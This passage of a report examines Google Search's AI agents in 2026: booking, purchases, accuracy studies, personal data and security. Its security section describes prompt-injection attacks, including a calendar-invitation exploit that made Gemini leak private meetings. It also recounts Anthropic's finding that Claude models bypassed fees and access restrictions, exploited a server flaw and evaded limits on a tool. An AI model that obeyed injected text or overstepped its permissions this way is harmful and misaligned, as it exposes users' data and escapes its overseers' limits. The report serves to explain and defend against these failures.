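Google also promised that people could run multiple agents at once, but gave no maximum. Its announcements explain how to create an agent and where to see active ones. Google promises that users can customise and manage their agents, but the announcements don't describe how to edit an agent's instructions or stop it. For example, someone who asked for flats under £1,500 and then got a pay rise needs to be able to raise the limit without starting again.

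The side panel may matter less for this kind of feature than it does in Antigravity. A programmer has to check the list because coding agents stop and wait for answers, whereas an information agent needs no attention until it sends a phone notification with something to report. The panel is still useful for removing old agents, such as one that is still searching for flats a month after the user has moved.

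### Dashboards and mini apps

Google has also brought part of Antigravity into Search. Search can use Gemini 3.5 Flash to write a small program in response to a request. Google announced two uses for this in May 2026. One is a layout made for a single question, such as an interactive picture of how a black hole bends space and time. Google promised to offer this to everyone for free that summer.

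The other use is closer to an agent manager. For work that goes on for weeks, such as planning a wedding or moving house, Search would build a dashboard or tracker that the user can return to. Google calls these mini apps. Branding in Asia's *Google Search Is No Longer Just a Search Engine* gives the example of a fitness tracker that draws on weather, maps and local information and updates with live data. Showmetech (2026), a Brazilian technology site, reported that users would be able to edit a mini app and share it through a link.

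A mini app such as a wedding tracker collects the facts in one place, but the person has to open it to notice that the caterer still hasn't confirmed. An information agent detects this for them but doesn't produce an overview. Someone planning a wedding would probably want both, with the agents' findings going into the tracker, but Google did not promise that combination in May.

It is unclear whether the mini apps have reached the public. Google planned to offer them "in the coming months", starting with Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, and in June Search Engine Journal still listed them as a plan. Google's *5 ways AI Mode in Search helps you enjoy the real world* (2026), published on 28 July, recommends a different tool, Canvas, which can create a guide to chess strategy and then a practice game against the computer. Search could therefore build small programs by then, but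 a chess game, unlike a wedding tracker, doesn't need to be updated as events change.

In these features, Antigravity writes the code out of sight and the user gets the finished tool. The features make Search more capable without giving the user more agents to manage.

### How accurate the answers are

The most detailed measurement from 2026 is a test of AI Overviews that Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran at the request of the *New York Times*. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI, each with a known answer. A program typed the questions into Google, saved each AI Overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each overview agreed with the known answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then compared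 every claim in the overview with the cited passages.

Oumi could assess 1,609 answers from early 2026, when Gemini 3 wrote the overviews. About 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. Another 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the passages didn't support, though such a claim may still be true. The passages supported 67% of individual claims. Overviews contained about three claims on average, and one unsupported claim, even an aside, was enough to keep an overview from counting as fully supported.

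The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, with Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026. It also reports that the unsupported share of correct answers rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's results give the same percentages for the 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, but as shares of all answers. Among correct answers alone, the unsupported share rose from about 42% to 60%. On this small set, the newer model was right more often, but its links supported its answers less well by either measure.

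Google's spokesman Ned Adriance replied that the study had "serious holes". He said that SimpleQA contained wrong answers and did not resemble what people search for. Webb answered that Google's models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. That largely answers the complaint about wrong answers. The complaint about realism is stronger, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. People who ask Google when the chemist closes may get wrong answers less often than one time in eleven.

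The finding about support has weaknesses that Google did not mention. Oumi kept only answers whose citations all pointed to particular passages, and it couldn't see what else Gemini had read. Some claims it counted as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on the same page. The hand check of HallOumi's verdicts covered only 25 correct overviews. Oumi also sells the kind of tool it used, so it gains from the finding that people need one. Even so, a user who follows a link to check a claim will often land on a passage that doesn't contain it.

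These percentages don't necessarily apply to AI Mode or information agents, because Oumi tested only AI Overviews, and Google has said that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques. The models also change quickly. AI Mode launched in March 2025 on a version of Gemini 2.0 and, after several changes, had reached Gemini 3.5 Flash by May 2026. In August, according to Rijo, people who test Search for a living disagreed about which model most users were getting. An agent left running for a year may send better or worse alerts over time, even if its user never changes the settings.

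SimpleQA's questions are also about settled facts, while a monitoring agent has to catch new ones. An anecdote in the *Times* article is closer to monitoring. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that mentioned the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when Hogan had died. The answer in the AI Overview was that there were no credible reports of the death, and it appeared directly above a link to an article about it. A monitoring agent that made the same mistake would not have sent an alert.

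An agent can also repeat false information it finds online. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast presenter, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and ranked himself first. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Adriance replied that Google's protections block most spam and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. That defence is fair for the hot-dog search, but it is weaker for an agent asked to report anything new on an obscure subject, where one blog post may be the only source.

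### False alerts

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the monitoring feature, so its error rates are unknown. An example with invented rates shows which error rates would matter most to users.

Suppose 200 new flats come onto the market in a week and 4 of them fit the user's request. The agent recognises 95% of the flats that fit and wrongly accepts 2% of those that don't.

- Correct alerts: 95% of 4 = 3.8
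- False alerts: 2% of 196 = 3.9

The agent has judged about 98% of the flats correctly, yet half of its alerts are wrong. Unsuitable flats outnumber suitable ones by 49 to 1, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of them produces as many alerts as the suitable flats do.

Making the agent better at recognising suitable flats would hardly help, because about half its alerts would still be wrong even if it caught all 4. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the unsuitable flats instead of 2%, the false alerts would fall to about 2, and roughly two alerts in three would be right. The share of wrong alerts rises as suitable flats become rarer. If only 1 of the 200 flats were suitable and the agent still wrongly accepted 2% of the others, about four alerts in five would be wrong.

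The agent could still be worth having, even though the user throws away half its alerts. Reading the 7.7 alerts at 2 minutes each takes about 15 minutes a week. Looking at all 200 listings for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, so the agent saves the user well over an hour.

The missed flats are harder to weigh because the user never hears about them. In this example, the agent overlooks one suitable flat every five weeks, and it could be the best of the twenty. A cautious user might occasionally check the full listings for flats the agent missed, but this takes up some of the time the agent saves.

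An independent tester could measure all this without access to Google's systems by setting up agents on subjects where a complete record exists, such as property listings or concert dates, and comparing the alerts with the record for a month or two. The tester should also time the alerts, since a correct alert about a flat is useless if it arrives after somebody else has rented it.

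## Booking, telephoning and buying for the user

By December 2026, Google Search could complete some purchases and hotel bookings with the user's approval. For most other bookings, it found suitable options and gave the user a link to the site where they could finish.

| Task | What Search does | Who finishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant table | Finds free tables | The user, on a booking site |
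| Event ticket or beauty appointment | Finds seats or times | The user, on a partner's site |
| Plumber or other home service | Compares prices and reviews | The user, through a link |
| Hotel room | Takes the booking and payment for ten partners | Search, after the user approves |
| Flight | Finds fares and tracks prices | The user, on an airline's or travel site |
| Question about price or stock | Phones businesses and sends the answers | Search, but the user still has to book or buy |
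| Appointment by phone | Phones the business and asks for a time | Search, where Google offers this |
| Goods from a participating shop | Takes payment through Google Pay | Search, after the user confirms, or the user on the shop's site |

Google offers the calls, the hotel bookings and the purchases only in the United States.

### Bookings that end in a link

Google calls its booking feature agentic booking. The user describes what they want. *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search* (Clemence, 2026) gives the example of a table for two on Saturday at seven in a dog-friendly Italian restaurant in Shoreditch. AI Mode looks for free tables on several reservation platforms and websites and shows a short list, with a link to a booking page for each restaurant, where the user makes the reservation.

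AI Mode finds restaurant tables by combining Google Maps, direct connections to booking companies, and Project Mariner, a Google system that operates websites through a browser (Stein, 2025, *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*). The restaurant receives an ordinary booking through a platform it already uses, and its staff may never know that an AI found the table.

Google first offered this in August 2025 to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. In November it opened restaurant booking to everyone in the country (Farago, 2025, *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search*). Event tickets and beauty appointments stayed in Labs, Google's programme for experimental features, although PPC Land (2026) describes all three as expanding together. The partners included OpenTable and Resy for restaurants, Ticketmaster and StubHub for tickets, and Booksy and Fresha for appointments.

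Google launched restaurant booking in AI Mode in the UK on 10 April 2026, three days after Pichai's interview, with eight booking platforms. The Keyword (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed how it chooses the platforms. AI Mode may therefore be less able to offer a restaurant that uses another platform or takes bookings only by phone, even if it suits the request well.

In May 2026 Google announced that agentic booking would cover many more local experiences and services. As a result, AI Mode began showing booking buttons for home services in the United States in November. *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration* (Schwartz, 2026) lists Angi, Thumbtack, Housecall and Jobber as the first partners. Stein said he had used AI Mode when his main drain backed up. It compared local prices, checked reviews and recommended plumbers, but even in this success story from Google, the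 user booked the plumber himself.

### Hotels and flights

Since 27 August 2026, users in the United States have been able to describe a trip to AI Mode, choose a hotel from its list and ask it to complete the booking. A "Continue on Google" button appears beside any of ten partners, including Marriott, Expedia and Booking.com. The user picks a room type, checks the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. According to *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026), the hotel or booking site still makes the sale, as the merchant of record, and handles customer service.

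Byers, a product manager for Search, told the travel publication PhocusWire that partners receive only the data relevant to the booking, and nothing about the traveller's earlier searches or conversation. Search still shows ordinary links to booking sites that don't take part. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* that the button began appearing in ordinary hotel results too in November, and that it takes the user from there into AI Mode.

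Hospitality Today's *Google was never going to save you* reports that an earlier feature, Book on Google, let people reserve hotels from the results page from 2015 until May 2022, when Google closed it, citing low use. The new version also helps people choose the hotel, which may give them a better reason to stay on Google and pay there. But the earlier failure suggests that people may not use a booking feature just because it works.

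In November 2025 Google promised to let people finish booking hotels and flights in AI Mode. Nine months later, Byers said the company was still thinking about flights. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, attributes the difficulty to the economics of airline ticket sales, fraud controls and complicated fares. If that is right, a more capable AI model won't solve the problem by itself.

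### Telephone calls

A dog groomer may not list prices or open appointments online, so customers have to ask. In July 2025 Google began phoning local businesses to ask on behalf of users throughout the United States, with higher limits for paying subscribers (Stein, 2025, *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*). Someone who searches for a groomer can press "Have AI check pricing" and fill in a form about what service they need and when. Google then phones several nearby businesses and emails the user their quotes. Google tells users to expect an answer in about 30 minutes. If it can't reach any of the businesses, it suggests others to try.

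In November 2025 Google began calling shops for users to ask whether they have a product, what it costs and whether there are any promotions. The calls first covered toys, electronics, and health and beauty products. Duplex, Google's system for holding telephone conversations, makes the calls, while a Gemini model helps choose the shops, suggests questions and summarises the replies (Srinivasan, 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*).

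Google appears to have separate calling features for checking prices and booking appointments. According to the help page for price checks, the service "will not create a booking". Google tells businesses that it may also call to book an appointment, once the customer has given a time, a type of service and the party size. A customer who has only received a quote still has to contact the business, and an open slot may be taken by then.

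An employee at the business has to answer each of Google's calls. Suppose 100 people each used to ring two salons before choosing one, and Google rings five for each of them. The salons would then answer 500 calls instead of 200 for the same 100 haircuts. Google argues that the answers can bring in customers. It also limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

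Google's system announces that it is automated and that it records the call. A business can refuse further calls by saying so on the phone or by changing a setting in its Google profile. Google doesn't offer the calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

Some businesses now use AI to answer the phone as well. Slang AI's *Google Business Profile* (2026) advises companies that use Slang's AI phone service to opt out of Google's automated calls. Slang warns that its AI may give Google's system unexpected replies, which could put wrong opening hours or other errors on the business's profile.

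### Purchases

Google began offering what it calls agentic checkout in November 2025. A shopper chooses an item, including its size and colour, and sets a maximum price. Search tracks the price and notifies the shopper when it falls to that level. If the shop takes part, the shopper can then confirm the purchase and delivery details, and an agent places the order on the shop's website with Google Pay. The first shops included Wayfair, Chewy and Quince.

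The agent buys only if the final price is no higher than the total the shopper confirmed. If the item sells out first or the card fails, the agent places no order and the shopper gets a message. Google tells shoppers who receive the wrong item to contact the shop, so the shop may have to deal with a mistake by an agent it didn't build. As of June 2026, the agent couldn't use discount codes or loyalty rewards, so buying through it could cost more than buying directly on the same website.

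On 15 October 2026 Google launched Universal Cart in Search and the Gemini app in the United States. The cart holds products from several shops and tells the shopper when prices drop or items are restocked. Google's May announcement, *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), said the cart would, for example, warn someone collecting parts for a computer if two parts didn't work together. The shopper can pay with Google Pay or move the items to the shop's own site, though *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) reports that this transfer works in only one direction. Google lists Canada, Australia and the UK as next, but *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the list doesn't mention the European Union.

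The cart's buttons soon appeared on ordinary results pages. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google panel that applied a discount code to a $70 phone case and offered it for $59.50. The largest button still led to the shop's website. But a shop can't see what a shopper has saved in the cart until the shopper transfers it, so it can't send a reminder to somebody who nearly bought the case.

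### The two protocols

Universal Cart relies on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for how agents and shops' computers exchange information. Google launched UCP in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, according to PPC Land. It is meant to cover everything from finding a product to support after the sale. UCP lets an agent request the price and place the order in a fixed format, so the agent doesn't have to find the right buttons on each shop's website, where a new page design can cause errors. Hotel booking doesn't yet depend fully on UCP. Byers said Google had started with a mix of technical connections and would move to UCP as the service grew.

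The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that the user authorised a payment. The user tells an agent which brands and products to buy and how much it may spend. AP2 stores these instructions as a mandate, a tamper-proof digital record that links the user, the shop and the payment company. If the user and the shop later disagree about a return, they can both check this record.

An April 2026 version of AP2 lets an agent pay when no human is present, for instance to buy limited-release tickets the moment they go on sale (The Next Web, *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*, 2026). Google planned to bring AP2 to Gemini Spark first. In Search's agentic checkout, the shopper still confirms each purchase.

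A mandate can prove that a purchase stayed within the user's limits, but not that the agent chose well. If the user authorises up to $80 for a pair of black boots, an uncomfortable pair at $79 still satisfies the mandate.

### A karaoke room in ten steps

To illustrate the wider range of bookings, Google's *A new era for AI Search* used a request for a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night that serves food late. Google promised current prices and availability, with links to finish the booking, but didn't list the steps involved. They are probably something like this:

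1. Work out which Friday and which part of town the user means.
2. Find venues with private karaoke rooms.
3. Rule out rooms that are too small for six.
4. Find the rooms that are free that evening.
5. Work out the price, which may be per room or per person.
6. Check when the kitchen closes.
7. Choose which venues to show.
8. Link each venue to the right booking page.
9. Enter the date, the time and the number of people.
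10. Confirm the booking and pay any deposit.

Search handles the first eight steps, and the user does the last two on the provider's site. Step 6 may be the hardest, because a venue can publish its closing time without mentioning that its kitchen closes at nine. Google's examples of businesses it will phone are in home repair, beauty and pet care, so the user may have to phone the karaoke bar themselves. The venue then has to provide the room and the food, regardless of the information Search gave the customer.

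Suppose an agent carried out all ten steps and got each one right 98% of the time. If a single error ruins the task, the agent would have about an 82% chance of completing it (0.98^10). The chance of completing five such tasks without a failure would be about 36% (0.98^50). On average, about four of the five would succeed, but the user might not know which one had failed. To get all five right 95% of the time, the agent would have to complete about 99.9% of its steps correctly.

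This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one task doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real errors often have a common cause. For example, an agent with the wrong home address for its user may get all five tasks wrong. If the five tasks always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all five succeeding would be 82% instead of 36%.

Checks and retries help a great deal. Suppose the agent checks each step, never mistakes a correct step for an error, and retries once when it notices an error, with the same 98% chance of success.

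| Errors the check catches | One task succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| Half | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 89% |

Retrying helps less when an agent's errors aren't independent. If the agent misread "Friday" the first time, it may misread it again. Retrying can also do harm at the end of a task. An agent can safely repeat a search for rooms, but if it repeats a payment because the confirmation page didn't load, the user may end up with two bookings.

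Search usually stops before the payment, so the user can catch a wrong date before it costs anything. A direct connection to a booking system also helps, by removing steps. With five steps instead of ten, the same agent would succeed 90% of the time without any checks.

### Tests on websites and in a simulated market

Web agents' test results vary widely with the tasks. The Online-Mind2Web benchmark contains 300 tasks on 136 real websites. In October 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates web pages, completed about 69% of the tasks. If each task took ten steps and errors were independent, the model would have got each step right about 96% of the time.

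*ClawBench* (2026), a test published in April, used tasks closer to the ones in Google's plans. It gave agents 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, appointments and job applications. The test software intercepted the final submission, so nobody received an unwanted order. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about a third of the tasks. Many required the agent to copy details from the user's documents into long forms, with many chances for error. Anthropic and its competitors have released much stronger models since, so a third is probably too low an estimate for December 2026.

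Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research found a different kind of failure in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for businesses such as restaurants and home-repair firms. The best models made nearly ideal choices when the search for businesses worked perfectly, but did worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a quick reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. A customer might never notice this error, because the agent would still have booked a plumber, but a worse one than it could have found.

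None of these tests measured agentic booking in Search, which should be easier where Search connects directly to booking companies and leaves the last step to the user.

### Shops and hotels that limit agents

Some businesses don't want other companies' agents on their websites. In July 2025 Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, added a notice to those shops' instructions for automated visitors, forbidding agents to complete a payment without a final review step. Google's agentic checkout asks the shopper to confirm first. Six months after adding the notice, Shopify was one of the partners when Google launched UCP.

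In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and ignoring demands to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court soon put it on hold.

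The customer's right to choose a helper is a strong argument for Perplexity. But the shop has to deal with fraud, wrong orders and returns, so it has a legitimate reason to know when software is placing an order. It also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, since a customer who sends an agent doesn't see the shop's other products.

Google has responded by making agreements with businesses and offering them a common standard, UCP. A shop that joins UCP chooses to accept orders from agents and remains the merchant of record. This avoids much of the conflict that arose between Amazon and Perplexity, but it gives Google considerable influence over which businesses can take orders inside Search. Hospitality Today describes the priority that large hotel chains receive in AI Mode as "a negotiated tier that Marriott can afford and most hotels cannot". A small hotel can still get into AI Mode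 through Google's partners Booking.com and Expedia, but it must pay their commission.

Google's approach also leaves some tasks to the user when a business doesn't join. Google did not name Amazon among the retailers for Universal Cart, so a shopper who finds the cheapest boots on Amazon has to go there to buy them.

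## Personal data, permission and security

An agent that arranges a trip to Lisbon needs information about the traveller and permission to act for them, while ordinary Search can find a good hotel there without either.

| What the agent needs | Example | Where Search gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier tasks | The user rejected hotels without a lift last spring | Saved search history |
| Preferences | The user is vegetarian | History, connected apps and the conversation itself |
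| Access to accounts | The flight confirmation is in Gmail | Apps the user has connected |
| Authority to act | Somebody has to pay for the room | The user's approval |

Ordinary Search uses history and preferences to improve its results, but it works without them, even for someone who hasn't signed in. An agent, however, will suggest hotels the user has already rejected if it has no record of those rejections. Google makes a similar argument to its employees in an internal roadmap that includes the phrase "knowing you extremely well", according to *Google Search AI Agent* (Abdullahi, 2026). The last two rows of the table show the problem Pichai raised in April, when he told Collison that Google first had to think through identity and access.

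### Personal Intelligence

Personal Intelligence is an optional setting that lets Google's AI use a person's data from apps such as Gmail and Photos. Google added it to AI Mode in January 2026 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. In May, Google extended it to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, and dropped the subscription requirement. Google added Calendar as a data source in July, according to Search Engine Journal.

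Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced on 23 November that Search would also connect to Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app. Only Wallet began rolling out that day. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reports that the other two were due in the following weeks. With Wallet connected, AI Mode can look for ways to cut everyday spending or suggest which credit card earns the most on a purchase. It can read account information but can't move or invest money. Drive would let it prepare a plan for tax season from documents, spreadsheets and PDFs.

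A separate Google feature with a similar name has let people in the United States link outside services to AI Mode since July. *Connect more of your apps to Search* (Mistry and Araújo, 2026) gives the example of a barbecue, for which AI Mode puts the ingredients in the user's basket at the grocery service Instacart and the user then checks out with Instacart. Search Engine Journal points out that Personal Intelligence uses a person's data as context, whereas these connections send requests to other companies. A user might be happy to allow one and not the other.

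### Which settings start switched on

AI Mode can't read people's email until they connect Gmail. By contrast, Google carried over people's earlier choices about search history when it reorganised those settings in 2026. The new setting, Search Services History, replaces Web & App Activity for Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News.

| Setting | Starting position | What remains after switching it off |
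|---|---|---|
| App connections | Off | Data from the apps that is already in the search history |
| Search Services History | On if Web & App Activity was on | Past history, until the user or the auto-delete timer removes it |
| Save media | On if Web & App Activity was on | Images, files and recordings saved earlier |
| Personalized Recommendations | On if both older settings were on | The search history |

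Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains how the older choices determine the new ones. Google said in an email to users, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, that it would turn on the new saved-media setting for everyone who had Web & App Activity on. Someone who had agreed years earlier to let Google keep typed searches could therefore find Google keeping their voice recordings too, unless they read the email and objected.

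Users can inspect much of this data. They can browse their history by service, download it, delete single items, or have Google delete everything after a chosen period. Newsroom America reports that a "Personalization" icon will soon appear below tailored answers and show what context AI Mode used. Users can also correct AI Mode in conversation, for example by telling it they are no longer vegetarian.

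Google warns that disconnecting an app, or deleting an email in it, doesn't delete anything from the user's search history. Turning off recommendations doesn't either, according to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*. So a person who disconnects Gmail after a trip stops AI Mode from reading new emails but may still have details of the trip in their search history.

### AI training

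At the January launch, Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* promised that AI Mode "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox". According to the help page, when AI Mode uses an email to answer a question, it may summarise the email, take an excerpt or infer something from it, and Google trains its models on the results. If the email is brief or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". A hotel confirmation is usually both, so Google could train a model on the whole message without breaking its promise about the inbox.

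Human reviewers also see a sample of this material. Before reviewers see it, Google reduces the personal information in it and disconnects it from the user's account, except when it is investigating abuse. Google advises people not to connect an app that contains confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but most people's inboxes contain such information.

According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, Google keeps training data for up to four years. By then it has cut the link to the account, so a user presumably can't find and delete that copy. Google also uses saved history for personalised advertising if the user allows it. Chen (2026) reports in an AI-assisted article, *AI Mode Personal Intelligence*, that according to Google's help page, data from connected apps can be used this way too.

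Until November 2026, people had to turn off their search history to keep Google from training on their searches. This was a problem for anyone who wanted an agent, because Personal Intelligence requires a saved history. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), published on 30 November, announced a setting that lets people opt out of AI training and keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, reports that the setting applies to future activity and will reach users worldwide over the coming months. Google counts data from connected apps as part of the history, so the opt-out should also cover the summaries of emails.

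### A trip planned from an inbox

Suppose a woman has booked a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel. She asks an agent to read her email, plan the weekend and arrange whatever is missing. Search can do only some of this today, but the example shows which permissions the whole job would need.

To find two travel confirmations, the agent has to search a user's mailbox, which also contains a letter from a hospital, her payslips and a friend's account of a divorce. Google connects whole apps, so she can't connect only her travel bookings. In the spring of 2026, connecting an app opened it to all of Google's Search services, including AI Mode, Maps and Shopping. She could instead upload the two confirmations to AI Mode, which takes a minute and exposes far less. The friend has no say, because Google asks only the mailbox's owner for permission.

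To arrange a late check-in for a user, the agent has to send the hotel her name and booking number. It doesn't need to say that a hospital appointment will delay her, even if it read about the appointment while looking for the booking. Google already limits what it shares with hotel partners to the data relevant to a booking. That limit is harder to apply to a message the agent writes itself, because the agent decides what is relevant.

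She also has to decide which actions need her approval. Search requires the user's approval before it buys anything, and Google designed Gemini Spark to check with the user before "major actions". An email can be as major as a payment. If the agent misreads the flight time and emails the hotel that she will arrive on Saturday instead of Friday, the hotel may give away her room on Friday.

One way to decide is to compare the cost of asking with the loss that asking would prevent. Suppose a request for approval takes 20 seconds of her time, worth about 8p at £15 an hour. The agent is about to pay £300 for a non-refundable room. There is a 2% chance that it has made a mistake, and she would notice half of such mistakes.

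- Expected loss without approval: 2% of £300 = £6
- Expected loss with approval: half of £6 = £3

Asking saves £3 on average and costs 8p, so the agent should ask. If the agent is only adding a museum to a list, a mistake takes her a few seconds to undo, and asking wastes her time. But the calculation assumes she reads what she approves. If an agent asks forty times in an afternoon, she will probably stop reading the requests, so the fortieth will protect her much less than the first.

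### Who pays for a mistake

If the hotel or booking site made the mistake, the user can complain to it. If the agent spent more than she authorised, the AP2 mandate, which records her instructions, should help her prove it.

The hard case is when an agent stays within its instructions but still gets the trip wrong. For example, it might misread an email and book a hotel room for Friday by mistake. The user approves the booking without noticing, and the hotel holds the room as ordered. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The user would probably have to pay unless the hotel or Google chose to refund her.

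Google acknowledges that Personal Intelligence may connect unrelated topics or misunderstand context, and suggests that users correct it with a follow-up or a thumbs down. That is a reasonable remedy for a bad restaurant suggestion, but it doesn't help if an agent has already booked a non-refundable room by mistake.

Courts have had few chances to consider the question. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the chatbot belonged to the company selling the ticket, the case gives little guidance about an agent that one company provides and a customer instructs to deal with another company.

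### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and has no fully dependable way to tell them apart. It usually succeeds, but sometimes it follows instructions in the material, as if a secretary read a letter demanding a copy of the boss's diary and thought the boss had asked for it.

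Anybody can send the traveller an email or publish a web page about Lisbon, so her agent can't avoid reading text by strangers. The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that an agent is most dangerous when it can access private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out, because an outsider can then instruct it to send out the data. Read-only access to Wallet prevents AI Mode from moving the user's money, but a list of someone's purchases is itself sensitive, and an agent that can also send information out could still reveal it.

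Google's security team described several defences for Gemini in June 2025. Google trains the model to resist malicious instructions and uses separate software to detect them in emails and files. It also adds reminders to keep to the user's request, removes suspicious links, and asks the user to confirm certain risky actions. In December 2025, Google's Chrome team described a further safeguard for the browser's agent, in which a second model checks each proposed action without reading the web page, so text on the page can't mislead it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can read and act on. The protections in Search may differ from those in Gemini and Chrome.

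In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that it had got past Gemini's defences with a calendar invitation. The invitation's text had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then copied details of private meetings into a new calendar entry and gave the victim a harmless-looking answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read the new entry. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. Miggo was testing Gemini's link to the calendar, and AI Mode did not yet have such a link.

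Another security company, Gray Swan, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without leaving any sign in the answer to the user. In a paper published in March 2026, the organisers reported that 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Every model failed at least occasionally, with attackers' success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't apply directly to Search, because both companies have since released newer models and a finished product has defences that a bare model lacks.

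Even the lowest rate would be a problem for a product as widely used as Search. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). Real attempts aren't independent, since a message that has failed once will often fail again. But this also means an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to many people.

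The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advised them to limit the harm a successful attack can do. For the trip to Lisbon, the agent could read the two confirmations but need the traveller's approval to send a message to a new address, so an attacker who wanted such a message sent would have to deceive the traveller too.

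### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also do things nobody asked for, even without outside interference. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case, all involving the company's own Claude models. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool.

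Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations publicly, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The cases show that a capable agent can act on real websites in ways its developer did not intend, but not how often this happens. Tests can also give a model more unusual tasks than someone booking a holiday would. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic still stopped giving its models live web access in internal evaluations. Google can't remove that access from Search's agents, because they are of little use without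 it.

The workaround for the fee is the most relevant case for Search. An agent told to find the cheapest room in Lisbon might get around a membership requirement to obtain a members-only price. The traveller might not notice this when approving the payment, because they would see only a good price. Google would have to restrict what the agent can do on a website before it reaches the payment page, and record what it does there.

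### Usefulness and privacy

Google argues that context makes answers more useful and saves people from repeating themselves. In one of its examples, a person needs a coat for a trip. AI Mode learns from the flight confirmation that they are going to Chicago in March, and suggests windproof coats in brands they like. The benefit is modest, since the person could have typed "Chicago in March". It is greater for a tax return, where the facts are scattered over many documents and the user may have forgotten some of them.

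Google also argues that people choose for themselves. "You choose if and when you opt in," Stein wrote of the new connections. This choice is a real protection, since someone who never connects Gmail can still use AI Mode. The claim is less true of search history, which many people first switched on under an older setting with a narrower scope. Euronews (2026) described the expanded collection of images, files and audio as part of a wider move by AI companies to mine people's everyday use of digital services. Google replies that users can opt out, and the new training control makes that easier because they no longer have to give up their history.

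Fortune (2026) warned that connected accounts could expose financial details from bank notifications, or a person's movements from photos and Maps, particularly if somebody broke into the Google account. An intruder could already read the mailbox, but with Personal Intelligence switched on, they could also ask AI Mode to find useful information in it.

Regulators have mostly focused on consent and responsibility. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to get a user's consent before combining personal data from its largest services, such as Search and Maps, with data from its other services. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in a January 2026 report on agents that organisations using them remain responsible for complying with data protection law. A company therefore can't excuse a privacy breach by saying that its agent acted without direct instructions.

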